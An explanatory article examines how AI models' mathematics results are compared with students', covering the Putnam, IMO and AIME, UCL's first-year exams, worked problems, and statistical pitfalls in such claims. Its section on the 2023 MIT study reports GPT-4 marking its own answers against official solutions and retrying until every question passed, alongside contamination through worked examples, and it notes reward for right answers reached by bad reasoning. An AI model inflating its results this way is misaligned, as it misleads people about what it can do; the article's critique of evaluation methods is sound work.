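# How Mathematics Competitions and Undergraduate Problem Sets Are Used to Compare AI with Students

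## What it means to say that an AI beats mathematics students

Researchers often judge how well an AI system does mathematics by giving it problems that students have worked on and comparing the scores. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a question. The problems come from university examinations, competitions, and collections that researchers put together for testing. When the model scores higher, people conclude that AI now does mathematics better than the students.

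The Chinese company DeepSeek tested a proof-writing model on the twelve problems of the 2024 William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, the leading mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 118 points out of 120, fully solving eleven problems and making minor errors in the other. The best student that year scored 90.

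The model and the student earned those two scores under different conditions, and the 90 is the score of one student among several thousand. Students sat the paper on 7 December 2024, and DeepSeek published its result in November 2025, when the problems had been public for most of a year. Students had six hours, and the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the contest, forbids calculators, computers and reference works (*The Premier Undergraduate Mathematics Competition*). DeepSeek's model began with 64 attempted proofs of each problem. It checked every attempt 64 times, picked the best ones and rewrote them to fix the faults it had found. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts then assessed the top-scoring proofs for DeepSeek, whereas the contest's own graders marked the students.

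Shao and colleagues describe this procedure in detail, but the summary "118 against 90" leaves it out. Other claims about the same contest have different gaps. The start-up Axiom received the 2025 problems from an official proctor as each half of the exam began, so nobody could have trained a model on them. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) lists all twelve as solved, but only eight within the exam time.

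### Where the problems come from

University examinations are the most direct source of comparisons, because the people who sit them are ordinary students of the subject. *Evaluating undergraduate mathematics examinations in the era of generative AI* (Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues, 2025) used the papers for all eight core first-year modules in mathematics at University College London. One question asks for a solution of 7x ≡ 1 mod 40, meaning a whole number x for which 7x leaves remainder 1 on division by 40. The answer is 23, since 7 × 23 = 161 = 4 × 40 + 1. A later part asks for y such that y⁷ ≡ 12 mod 41. The student needs Fermat's little theorem, which implies that y⁴⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 41 (unless 41 divides y). Raising both sides to the power 23 turns y⁷ into y¹⁶¹, which by the theorem has the same remainder as y, so y ≡ 12²³ ≡ 35 mod 41. The question leads from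 a routine calculation to a theorem from the lectures, and the student has to notice that the 23 from the first part is useful in the later one.

Competition problems come with no such path. Problem A2 in MAA's *Putnam 2025 Solutions* (2026) asks for the largest number a and the smallest number b such that

a·x(π − x) ≤ sin x ≤ b·x(π − x)

for every x between 0 and π. Both numbers come quickly. At the midpoint, x = π/2, the sine is 1 and x(π − x) is π²/4, so b cannot be smaller than 4/π². Close to x = 0 the ratio of sin x to x(π − x) approaches 1/π, so a cannot be larger than that. These are the right answers, a = 1/π and b = 4/π², but so far nobody has shown that the inequalities hold at all the points in between. One of the MAA's solutions does it by proving that the ratio rises all the way from 0 to π/2, after which symmetry takes care of the other half. Someone with a graph plotter could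 read off both constants and still have no proof.

The remaining source of problems is the benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks reuse old contest problems and others contain new ones. In *Putnam-like dataset summary*, Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues (2025) describe 96 original problems that they wrote with Google DeepMind in the style of the Putnam. One easy problem is to find the length of the longest run of consecutive integers in which every number is a product of two primes. The run 33, 34, 35 works (3 × 11, 2 × 17, 5 × 7). A run of four would have to include a multiple of 4. The only multiple of 4 that is a product of two primes is 4 itself, and its neighbours 3 and 5 are both prime, so the longest run has three numbers.

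Bieganowski and colleagues tested six AI models on a new collection of problems for which there were no student scores. To gauge its difficulty, they also ran the models on the real 2024 Putnam, where all six did worse. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 8.7 points out of 10 per problem on the new collection and 7.2 on the Putnam. They also say that their marking scheme gave more partial credit than the Putnam does. They conclude that the models did remarkably well compared with human contestants, but this compares the models' scores on easier, more generously marked problems with students' scores on the real Putnam.

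### Why mathematics

Mathematics has more questions that a machine can mark than most subjects do. A verifiable problem is one whose solution can be checked mechanically, either by comparing the final answer with a key or by running a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tests models on contests soon after they take place. The project's software turns each model's answer into an algebraic expression and tests whether it equals the official one, so a correct fraction written in an unusual form still counts. A second language model also compares the two answers, and a person reviews any case where it disagrees with the software. For proofs in ordinary prose, the project still relied on two human graders per solution.

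Competitions are also useful because people have already taken them, so researchers don't have to recruit students and persuade them to try hard. Balunovic and colleagues could compare the models' results on the AIME, a contest for American school students, with those of the top 1% of entrants, who averaged 84.4%. Competitions also supply new problems every year, which their organisers have already checked for originality.

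Testing models on competitions is also cheap. Balunovic and colleagues spent about $2,000 on model fees to test more than 50 models on seven competitions. By comparison, Humanity's Last Exam, a private collection of hard questions in dozens of subjects, offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions.

### The competitions

Four contests come up again and again.

| Contest | Who sits it | Problems | Time | Maximum |
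|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) | School students | 15, each with an integer answer | 3 hours | 15 |
| USAMO (USA Mathematical Olympiad) | School students | 6 proofs | 9 hours over two days | 42 |
| IMO (International Mathematical Olympiad) | School students in national teams | 6 proofs | 9 hours over two days | 42 |
| Putnam | Undergraduates | 12, with full justification | 6 hours in one day | 120 |

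Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes it the easiest of the four to mark by machine. The first problem in *2025 AIME II Solutions* (LIVE by Po-Shen Loh) is typical. It describes six points on a line and one off it, gives seven distances, and asks for the area of a triangle. A contestant who writes the correct answer, 468, gets the mark regardless of their reasoning.

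According to the MAA, American school students who score high in its earlier rounds go on to the AIME, the best AIME scorers to the USAMO, and the best USAMO scorers to a summer programme and further tests that decide the national team for the IMO. The USAMO and the IMO each have six problems, worth seven points each. According to the IMO rules published by the Mathematical Olympiad Foundation of Japan, contestants may bring only writing and drawing instruments.

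The Putnam has two three-hour sessions, each with six problems worth ten points each. SUNY Geneseo, a public college in New York State, tells students they must show every necessary step to earn full credit. The MAA admits only enrolled undergraduates without a bachelor's degree, and each may enter at most four times.

The AIME, the USAMO and the IMO are contests for school students, and only the Putnam is for undergraduates. The regulations of the IMO require contestants to have been in full-time primary or secondary education. Even so, people often cite AIME and IMO results to support claims about undergraduates. The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is also often used to test models, is for school students too, despite its name.

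A model that does well in university contests will not necessarily do well in school ones. In 2025 the models in MathArena scored above 90% on the International Mathematics Competition, which is for university students, and at most 38.1% on the IMO, which is for school students. Bieganowski and colleagues attribute the gap to university contests drawing on academic topics that language models have mastered, while IMO problems need fewer advanced methods and more originality. That gap did not last. Experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached 35 of 42 points at the 2025 IMO. In July 2026 two Chinese companies reported full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, and Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited one of them with the first perfect score by an AI.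 Even so, school and university contests test different skills and have different entrants.

### From a higher score to better reasoning

Suppose a model has scored higher than some students on some paper. To conclude that it is better than students at mathematical reasoning, one needs six premises:

1. The people in the comparison are the people the claim names.
2. The marking is right.
3. The problems were new to the model.
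4. The model and the people worked under comparable conditions.
5. Equal scores indicate equal ability.
6. The test still measures ability after developers have aimed at it.

Saying that a model is "better" than students requires more assumptions than saying that it outscored a particular group of people on a particular exam, which requires only correct marking and an accurate description of the group.

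Whether an AI beats students can depend on which students it is compared with. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), 4,335 students took part in the 2025 Putnam. The top score was 110, the average about 10 and the median 2. A model that solved one problem perfectly and left the other eleven blank would have outscored at least half the entrants. Its developer could truthfully say that it beat the typical entrant, though it would have needed 111 points to beat the best one.

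Marking matters most when scores are close. DeepSeek's lead over the best student was 28 points, nearly three problems, so graders would have had to be very generous to reverse the order. A lead of two or three points could depend on the marking, particularly because outsiders lack the official marking scheme. For this reason, Bieganowski and colleagues, who marked models' answers to the 2024 Putnam themselves, warn against comparing their marks directly with the official ones. What graders check also matters. On problem A2 above, a grader who looked only at the two constants would give full marks to a lucky guess.

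Even a wide margin over students can be misleading if the model was trained on the problems, because a model that has learned the solutions to an exam can get full marks on it. Researchers use "contamination" to mean that test problems, or close variants of them, were in the data a model was trained or tuned on. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of it in leading models' results on the 2024 AIME.

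The mathematician Emily Riehl objects to the conditions of these comparisons in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, written after the 2025 IMO. Models often produce many solutions and submit the one they rate highest, a strategy known as best-of-n. Riehl compares this to several students working separately, then meeting to choose the best solution and handing in only that one. Human scores would probably rise under the same rule. Riehl also quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said the organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results, including how much computing power the companies had used and whether any person had helped.

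The premise about equal scores is harder to see because we nearly always take it for granted with people. An examiner can draw conclusions about a whole course from a handful of questions because students who can do these questions can usually do others like them. Whether the same holds for a language model has to be tested. Different problems may be hard for models than for people. On the 96 Putnam-style problems, which their writers had arranged in order of difficulty, the models did better on the fourth level than on the third.

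Mathematics is good for both testing and training AI because answers are easy to check. Developers can give a model huge numbers of problems with known answers and reward it for each one it gets right. Shao and colleagues credit this method with taking models from poor results on the AIME and HMMT to near-perfect ones within a year. They also point out that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still be rewarded. The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

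## Course examinations: a model and a class sit the same paper

A comparison is easiest to interpret when the model and the students answer the same questions and the same people mark both. Walker and colleagues did this in 2025 with the eight first-year exam papers from University College London (UCL), in a study they later retitled *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*. Each exam paper was worth 100 marks, and together they had 33 questions, each in several parts. Students had no notes or books.

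In March 2025 the researchers sent each question to the model then behind ChatGPT, a version of GPT-4o. They typed the mathematics as text and replaced the one diagram with a description in words. In a short instruction, they told the model to answer as an undergraduate in a UK examination and to be "precise, thorough and concise". They gave it no lecture notes or account of what the course had covered. They asked for eight answers to each question and kept the first five complete ones, for a total of 165 answers.

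The researchers then turned the model's answers into 40 handwritten scripts, five for each paper, and submitted them with the students' scripts. As far as the researchers know, the markers did not know when they started that any script came from a machine. This removes the worry that markers who knew might have been harsher or more lenient with the model.

The model averaged 71.1 over the eight papers, compared with 69.1 for the 128 students who sat all eight. Walker and colleagues describe the model's mark as a low first-class degree, the top grade in the British system.

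The model's two-mark lead is small. The students' averages had a standard deviation of 15.1, meaning that a typical student was about 15 marks from the class average. With 128 students, the class average is uncertain by about 15.1/√128 ≈ 1.3 marks, so the model's lead is about one and a half times that uncertainty. If the students' true average were the same as the model's, a gap at least this large would occur about 13% of the time (p = 0.13). The result doesn't show whether the model was better than the class or equal to it.

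The marks for the separate modules differ much more.

| Module | Model's mean | Students' mean | Model's lead | Model's standard deviation | Students' standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariable Calculus | 86.2 | 63.7 | 22.5 | 4.9 | 15.5 |
| Real Analysis | 81.4 | 67.2 | 14.2 | 4.4 | 19.0 |
| Mechanics and Dynamics | 71.6 | 65.5 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Applied Mathematics | 74.2 | 69.4 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 16.8 |
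| Calculus and Probability | 76.8 | 75.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| Groups and Matrices | 63.6 | 70.6 | −7.0 | 6.5 | 15.4 |
| Logic and Linear Algebra | 61.4 | 74.0 | −12.6 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| Integration | 53.8 | 66.8 | −13.0 | 4.4 | 24.8 |
| Overall | 71.1 | 69.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 15.1 |

The model scored higher than the class in five modules and lower in three. Its overall lead depends on Multivariable Calculus, where it beat the class by 22.5 marks. Without that module, the students would lead by about 0.9 marks.

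Walker and colleagues attribute part of the Multivariable Calculus result to a programming question, which the model answered almost perfectly every time. That can't be the whole explanation, since they also report that the model did even better on another question in the same exam that involved no programming.

In Integration, the model averaged 53.8 against the students' 66.8. When the researchers reviewed the scripts, they found that the model had relied on results students usually meet in their third year. The module builds the theory of integration from first principles, so a proof that starts from an advanced theorem can skip the work the examiner wants to see. Suppose students are asked to prove that every continuous function on a closed interval can be integrated. A third-year student could do this in one line by quoting Lebesgue's criterion. The argument would be valid, but a first-year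 examiner could reasonably give it few marks.

The model therefore lost some marks more because it didn't know the syllabus than because its mathematics was weak. A year of lectures had taught the students what they were allowed to assume, but nobody had told the model. However, Walker and colleagues point out that the same problem didn't seem to arise in Real Analysis, another module built on rigorous proof, where the model scored 81.4.

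They also sorted the question parts by the kind of work each required. The model averaged 82% on factual knowledge, 76% on routine procedures and 67% on applying ideas in new situations, which is roughly the order one would expect of a student. Marks varied widely within each group, though, and full marks were the most common result in all three.

### Why the model looked so consistent

In the UCL study, the overall standard deviation was 1.5 for the model and 15.1 for the students, which makes the model look ten times as consistent. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers combined the model's marks.

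Walker and colleagues had five separate answers from the model to each question, and no single run covered a whole examination. They could combine any answer to one question with any answer to another, so a four-question paper has 5⁴ = 625 possible scripts. The 33 questions in the full first year have 5³³ possible combinations, more than 10²³. They plotted the model's marks from a large random sample of these combinations, and separately calculated the mean and the spread from the marks on each question.

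Mixing answers like this is legitimate because the model produced each one independently. But good and bad luck tend to cancel out, because a combination with a poor answer in Mechanics is no more likely than any other to have a poor one in Real Analysis.

The table is enough to show how large the effect is. When marks are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. Writing σ₁ to σ₈ for the standard deviations in the eight modules, the standard deviation of the average is

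√(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₈²) / 8.

For the model, the squares add up to about 151.4. The square root of that is 12.3, and dividing by 8 gives the published figure of 1.5.

Now suppose the model's marks rose and fell together, so that a run that did well in one module did equally well, relative to the average, in all the others. High marks in one module would no longer offset low marks in another, so the standard deviation of the average would be the plain average of the eight standard deviations, 33.8/8 ≈ 4.2. The overall spread would be nearly three times as large, even though the marks in each module were no more variable than before.

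If the students' marks in different modules were independent, the same calculation would give an overall standard deviation of about 6.2, or about 17.1 if the marks were perfectly correlated. The actual figure, 15.1, is close to the upper limit. It implies an average correlation between modules of roughly 0.74, so students who do well in one module mostly do well in the rest.

Mixing marks from different students would make the class look far more consistent without changing any of the marks. If each imaginary student had eight marks taken from different people, such as Mechanics from one and Real Analysis from another, the class would have a spread of about 6.2 instead of 15.1.

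Some of the model's consistency remains after this correction. Each module mark in the table is a sum of independent marks for four or five questions, so the model's spread within a module is also smaller than it would be if those marks were positively correlated. Even with perfect correlation between questions and between modules, the model's overall standard deviation would be under 9. Walker and colleagues also found that the model's marks on individual questions generally varied less than the students' did.

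The two standard deviations measure different things. The students' figure mostly reflects differences between 128 people, some of whom know much more mathematics than others. The model's figure measures how much its mark would vary if it took the examinations again. A fair human comparison would require one student's marks on many equivalent papers, and nobody has that data. Walker and colleagues attribute most of the gap in spread to the independence of the model's answers.

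Consistency matters to them for a practical reason. If a whole class took these papers at home and handed in ChatGPT's answers, the marks would bunch together and a lecturer would learn very little about who understood the course. The calculation above leaves that argument intact, since students who copied separate answers from the model would get this kind of narrow spread, but it weakens any claim that the model has a steadier grasp of mathematics than a student.

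### The claim that GPT-4 could pass MIT's courses

Two years before the UCL study, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had achieved a perfect score on a test set of university coursework. The claim was much bolder than the UCL study's, and it spread across social media. The test set was drawn from 1,679 questions, divided into 4,550 parts, from 30 courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

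The test set had 288 questions, chosen at random from those with a solution on file and no images. Most of the full collection was some kind of homework, and only 1,217 of its 4,550 parts came from midterm or final examinations. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model could meet the requirements for a degree, rather than whether it would score higher than MIT's students.

GPT-4 first answered each question without help, then marked its own answer from 0 to 5 against the official solution. If the answer scored below 5, the model tried again with three similar questions and their answers in the prompt. Questions that still scored below 5 went through further rounds, in which the researchers asked the model to reason step by step, then to criticise and revise its answer, and finally to answer in the role of experts it had named as suited to the question. The share of questions solved rose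 from 90% to 93%, 95%, 97% and finally 100%.

A procedure like this can only raise the score, because the model keeps the credit when the marker wrongly accepts an answer but gets another try when the marker wrongly rejects one. Suppose the marker accepts one wrong answer in ten, and the model cannot solve a particular question. Its chance of getting credit is 10% with one attempt and 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, with five, and with enough attempts even a fairly careful marker will give it credit for nearly every question.

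Within days, three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, criticised the paper in *What follows is a critical analysis*. They argued that much of the test data was contaminated and compared the model to a student who sees the answers just before the exam. Wccftech (2023), a technology news site, summarised their main objections.

Ten of the questions couldn't be solved as written. A question might, for example, refer to a circuit that the text leaves out. If all ten were in the test set of 288, no method could have legitimately scored above 278 out of 288, or 96.5%. A perfect score on impossible questions is evidence that either the model had access to the answers or the marking was wrong.

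The students found that the model had been given answers through the worked examples. Zhang and colleagues had used software to choose the examples whose text was most similar to the question being asked. They had also split long questions into parts and repeated the shared introduction at the start of each, so two parts of one question would look very similar to the software. Two versions of the same exercise would too. As a hypothetical example, suppose a question asks for a whole number x for which 3x leaves remainder 1 on division by 20. If the worked example asks for the inverse of 3 modulo 20, which is the same number, and gives the answer 7, the model only has to copy it.

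Chowdhuri and colleagues also objected that the program used the official answers to decide when to stop. A student in the same position would hand in the exam, hear from someone with the solutions which answers were wrong, and resubmit those until all were correct. This is different from giving a model several attempts and letting it choose the best.

To see how much the marking mattered, Chowdhuri and colleagues reran the first round, which had no worked examples, and had people mark the answers. When they posted their figures, they had checked 96 answers, of which about 58% were correct, 32% were incorrect, and the rest were either mostly correct or invalid. The students warned that their marking was unfinished and that some of it came from volunteers with PhD-level expertise, so the 58% is provisional. But even if all the doubtful cases were counted as correct, the total would be only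 about 68%, compared with the 90% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for that round.

An appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper contains another odd result. For 147 parts in the wider collection, the official solution was an image. GPT-4 could only reply in text, but its recorded success rate on these parts was 89%, slightly above its average on everything else. It may have described some of the images well enough to deserve credit, but generous marking seems a likelier explanation for most of the parts marked correct.

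The best argument for this approach is that models should get at least the learning methods that people have, including previous examples and several attempts with a chance to correct mistakes. Iddo Drori, a senior member of the team, made this argument in slides for a talk that February (Drori, 2023). Students prepare for exams with problem sets and old papers, so it is reasonable to let a model see similar questions. But students don't have the three closest matches to each exam question, with answers, in front of them during the exam, and they have to find their own mistakes. In the MIT test, the official solution determined which answers needed correcting.

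On 24 June 2023, nine days after the paper went online, three MIT professors who had co-written it issued a statement. In the statement, as quoted by Wccftech, they said that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors, although he knew of problems that needed fixing first. They ended: "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." One of the three also said that the team lacked instructors' permission to use their course materials, according to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarises reporting by the Chronicle of Higher Education.

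How good GPT-4 was at MIT's coursework in 2023 remains unclear. It could probably answer more than half of the questions in text form, if the students' partial check is a fair guide. The faults were in how the reported score got from there to 100%.

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), a better-designed study from the same period, shows one way to avoid the marking problem. Researchers collected questions from university courses and asked the teaching staff who had written the open-ended ones to mark GPT-4's answers. Models have since become better markers, but *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (July 2026), which tested six model set-ups on an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam, still recommended them only as assistants whose marks a person can check.

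### Other courses and newer models

UCL's papers covered only the first year, and the same family of models did worse on later material. In *Exploring the use of AI in mathematics and statistics assessments*, Chongchitnan, Parker and colleagues at the University of Warwick tested GPT-4o on 122 assignment questions from all years of the mathematics and statistics degrees. It earned a first-class mark on first-year work, but its overall mark was in the middle of the lower second class, two classes below a first. Lecturers complained that its proofs were vague and missed steps.

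The Warwick team used a rough scale, rating each answer good, adequate or poor and counting these as 85, 52 and 17 marks, so a model with 122 perfect answers would have scored 85. They also compared GPT-4o with the university's grade boundaries rather than with a class that had answered the same questions. Its lower second is therefore the university's grade for work of that level, and students may have scored differently on the same questions.

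*Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus* (2025) includes a small comparison with real classes. The researchers gave Google's Gemma model exams from Calculus I, II and III and marked its answers with the scheme used for students. On three final exams, Gemma scored 74.0%, 80.0% and 74.6%, against class averages of 73.0%, 72.9% and 71.3%. On one of the earlier exams, it scored 74.0% and the class averaged 80.3%.

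Gemma took each exam only once, so we can't tell how much its marks would vary between attempts. In the UCL figures, the model's mark for a single module had a standard deviation of between 3 and 6.5. If Gemma's marks varied by a similar amount, its one-point lead on the first final would be meaningless, and even its seven-point lead on the second might shrink considerably on another run.

All of these marks are out of date as a guide to what AI can do now. Walker and colleagues called theirs a crude lower bound when they published them, because they had given the model no course materials and no chance to revise. They had also tested the standard chatbot of the time, although reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were already available and considerably better at mathematics.

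*AI for Mathematics* (2026), a review of the field, tested five models on 100 problems from final examinations in 11 undergraduate mathematics subjects at Peking University. GPT-4, which had scored 90% on the first round of the MIT test when it marked its own answers, scored below 60. Several of the four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored above 90.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on South Korea's university entrance exam in November 2025. The team prepared all 46 questions within two hours of their release, too soon for any model to have trained on them. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored 100 out of 100 in some set-ups, and three models from other developers scored above 97. University applicants take this exam, so the results are weak evidence of how models compare with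 undergraduates.

Newer models don't score this high on every set of course questions. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark of questions that university instructors had tested. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 66.0% on one measure and 59.7% on a stricter one, and GPT-5.2 scored 55.8% and 48.8%. Models often found some of the quantities a question asked for but got at least one wrong. The researchers limited how much reasoning a model could write before answering, which may have lowered the scores.

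A model from early 2026 scored about 60% on one set of course questions, while older models scored over 90% on another. The sets differ in their questions and marking, which evidently affect the score more than a year of progress does, so the lower score does not show that models got worse. The UCL design is useful because comparing a model with a class that sat the same paper is the simplest way to tell whether a mark of 60% is good or bad.

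UCL found that results varied between subjects across its eight modules, and better models still show this unevenness. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts marked models' proofs of university-level problems and passed those that earned at least 90% of the credit. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4% of the problems overall. It passed on every problem in ordinary differential equations, where a standard method often leads straight to the solution, but on only 72.7% in combinatorics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also passed on every differential equations problem, but on only 15.8% of those in graph theory. An average over a degree course would hide these differences, as the UCL average of 71.1 hides a mark of 53.8 in Integration.

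In August 2026, an MIT committee on the use of AI in teaching acknowledged that AI can already do many of the problems and assignments in the university's classes (MIT 2026). The committee expects most classes to need careful review, and it sees signs that AI is upending basic elements of an MIT education, including problem sets and take-home exams. Problem sets supplied 2,820 of the 4,550 parts in the 2023 collection.

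## Which people the model is compared with

The reference group is the people whose scores are compared with a model's. In the UCL study, it was 128 first-year students who had taken the same core modules. Most other comparisons have a vaguer reference group. "Undergraduates" could mean all university students, those studying mathematics, those who enter a competition, or the few who win it. These groups would get very different scores on the same problems.

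### Who enters the Putnam

The Putnam is voluntary and open to undergraduates in any subject. According to Harvey Mudd College's *Harvey Mudd Students Place 11th Nationwide in Putnam Competition*, 33 of the college's students entered in 2025. Eight of them finished in the top 500, about twice the rate for all entrants, so the standard of entrants differs a lot between universities.

The median score of 2 and the average of about 10 don't show how widely scores varied. MAA's *Announcement of Winners* lists the rank for every score, so readers can work out how many people reached each level. It counts 4,329 participants, six fewer than the total the MAA gave in March 2026.

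| Score | Entrants with at least this score | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 0.02% |
| 80 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 60 | 71 | 1.6% |
| 40 | 275 | 6.4% |
| 20 | 881 | 20.4% |
| 10 | 1,727 | 39.9% |
| 1 | 2,617 | 60.5% |

The other 1,712 entrants scored zero. The competition is so hard that it barely separates the lower half of the field. A zero is weak evidence of how a student would do in a first-year calculus exam, and some of these entrants may be getting top marks in their courses.

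Of the 25 highest-ranking Putnam participants, 20 were at MIT, so comparing a model with the top scorers mostly means comparing it with students from one university. MIT attracts some of the strongest young problem-solvers in the world.

### Where AxiomProver would have ranked

Axiom Math's system, AxiomProver, worked on the 2025 Putnam problems on the day of the competition and wrote its proofs in Lean. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives the time and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) for each problem.

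| Problem | When solved | Minutes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | During the exam | 110 | 7 million |
| A2 | During the exam | 185 | 6 million |
| A3 | During the exam | 165 | 8 million |
| A4 | During the exam | 107 | 8 million |
| A5 | Afterwards | 518 | 9.1 million |
| A6 | Afterwards | 259 | 16 million |
| B1 | During the exam | 270 | 7 million |
| B2 | During the exam | 65 | 2 million |
| B3 | During the exam | 43 | 2.9 million |
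| B4 | Afterwards | 112 | 249,000 |
| B5 | During the exam | 354 | 18 million |
| B6 | Afterwards | 494 | 21 million |

The listed times for the eight problems solved during the exam total 1,299 minutes, or nearly 22 hours, so the system must have worked on several at once. The times for B1 and B5 are still hard to explain, because they are 270 and 354 minutes and the afternoon session, which included both problems, lasts only three hours. The listed times may be totals for several agents running in parallel, since Axiom Math describes AxiomProver as a multi-agent system.

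The token counts are puzzling too. B4's proof is 1,061 lines long, but the problem used a small fraction of the tokens of any other. Axiom says in its commentary that A6 had the second-highest token count of the twelve, while the list above puts it third. These figures are good enough to show that the run was long and expensive by a student's standards, but not to compare problems.

Axiom's deadline was also looser than the students'. Axiom counted everything solved by 4 p.m. Pacific time, when the whole exam was over, so a morning problem solved in the afternoon would count. Students had to finish the morning problems in the morning session.

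The MAA did not mark AxiomProver's work. If each of the eight proofs had earned the full ten points, its score would have been 80, which two students also got and which the MAA table puts at rank 19. That score would have placed it in the group of eight students who each received $250. Full marks on all twelve problems would have given it 120 points, ten more than the best student, but AxiomProver needed several days to solve them all.

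At rank 19, AxiomProver beat 4,309 of the 4,329 entrants on this exam and finished 30 points behind the best one. Apart from the doubts about timing, a developer could correctly say it was "better than 99% of Putnam entrants" on the day. The claim "better than the best undergraduates" would be wrong unless the late solutions counted.

The table does not show directly how AxiomProver compares with mathematics majors as a whole, because it does not separate entrants by subject and most mathematics students never enter. Those who don't enter would presumably do worse than those who do. If so, AxiomProver's 80 points, which beat 99.5% of entrants, would beat an even larger share of all mathematics majors and of all undergraduates. It is therefore quite safe to claim that AxiomProver would outscore nearly any undergraduate on a Putnam paper.

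Shortening this to "better than undergraduates at mathematics" is misleading, because most undergraduates have never practised for a contest like the Putnam, and a degree covers much that the Putnam leaves out. UCL's first-year papers included applied mathematics and a programming question. We can't infer from AxiomProver's rank on one contest how it would do on those papers, or whether it could attempt some of them.

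A model's rank can also depend on which year's contestants it is compared with. Nous Research, an AI start-up, gave its open-source model Nomos 1 the 2025 problems and reported a score of 87 points. VentureBeat reported that the model ranked second, but that rank came from the 2024 results, when 3,988 students took part. In the 2025 results, 87 points ranks tenth. A score of 90, which won in 2024, would have come seventh in 2025. The problems and students were different, so a score from one year has no meaningful rank in another.

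The 2025 Putnam is the most recent with scores for both people and AI systems. No AI results for the December 2026 contest had appeared by 6 December.

### How much twelve problems can show

AxiomProver solved eight problems out of twelve on one paper. On another Putnam paper, it might have solved six or ten. The usual way to put a number on this is to treat the problems as a random sample. If p is the share of problems solved and N is the number of problems, the standard error of p is

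√(p(1 − p)/N).

Balunovic and colleagues use this formula for MathArena's results. With p = 8/12 and N = 12, the standard error is about 0.136. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from 40% to 93%.

Those limits are far apart on the 2025 table. Forty per cent is about five problems, or 50 points, which was rank 113, while 93 per cent is about eleven problems, or 110 points, which was first place. Someone who knew only that AxiomProver had solved eight of twelve problems couldn't tell whether it would usually finish outside the top hundred or level with the winner.

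The formula is crude for so few problems. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative that works better with small samples, runs from 39% to 86%. The simple formula fails for a perfect score, because p(1 − p) is then zero and so is the margin of error. Yet a system with a 78% chance of solving each problem would still solve all twelve on about one test in twenty, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05.

All of these calculations depend on two assumptions that are not quite true. The first is that the twelve problems are a random draw from a larger pool, such as all the problems the Putnam committee might set. The second is that the draws are independent, so that getting one type of problem doesn't make another more or less likely.

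The committee wants each paper to have some easier and some harder problems, so two papers resemble each other more than two random draws would. A system that always solved the eight easiest problems on a paper and never solved the other four would score eight out of twelve every year, and the interval from 40% to 93% would be far too wide. But committees and their tastes change. A system that is good at algebra and poor at geometry could do much better under one committee than under the next, and the interval might then be too narrow.

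Students' scores also depend on the choice of problems. The student who scored 110 was the best of more than 4,000 on one set of twelve problems, and someone else might have won on another set. The winner of a large competition has usually had some luck, so the top human score is a slightly unfair target for a model that takes the exam once.

This uncertainty affects only claims about Putnam problems in general, not the claim that AxiomProver solved eight problems on the 2025 paper.

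Running a model several times doesn't make up for a shortage of problems. Balunovic and colleagues gave GPT-5 four attempts at each of 20 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require programming. They report 55% correct, plus or minus 10.9 points. In their formula for the margin, they define N as the number of questions, but the formula gives 10.9 only if N is 80, the number of attempts. With N = 20, the margin is 21.8 points.

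Four attempts at one problem give a better estimate of the model's chances on that problem, but no information about problems it hasn't seen. If a model always succeeds or always fails on the same problems, the extra attempts add no information and the right margin is 21.8. If its success is pure chance each time, the right margin is 10.9. Real models fall between these extremes.

### Human scores from smaller or stronger groups

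The Putnam has thousands of human scores, but benchmarks that researchers assemble themselves often have very few. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, which became one of the standard tests for language models. To get what they called a rough comparison with people, they gave 20 randomly chosen test problems to six university students. The students had one hour, or three minutes per problem, and had to do their calculations by hand.

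The researchers described the six participants mainly by how they felt about mathematics. One who disliked it solved 8 of the 20 problems, one who was ambivalent solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. A participant who had competed in the USAMO several times and a three-time IMO gold medalist each solved 18.

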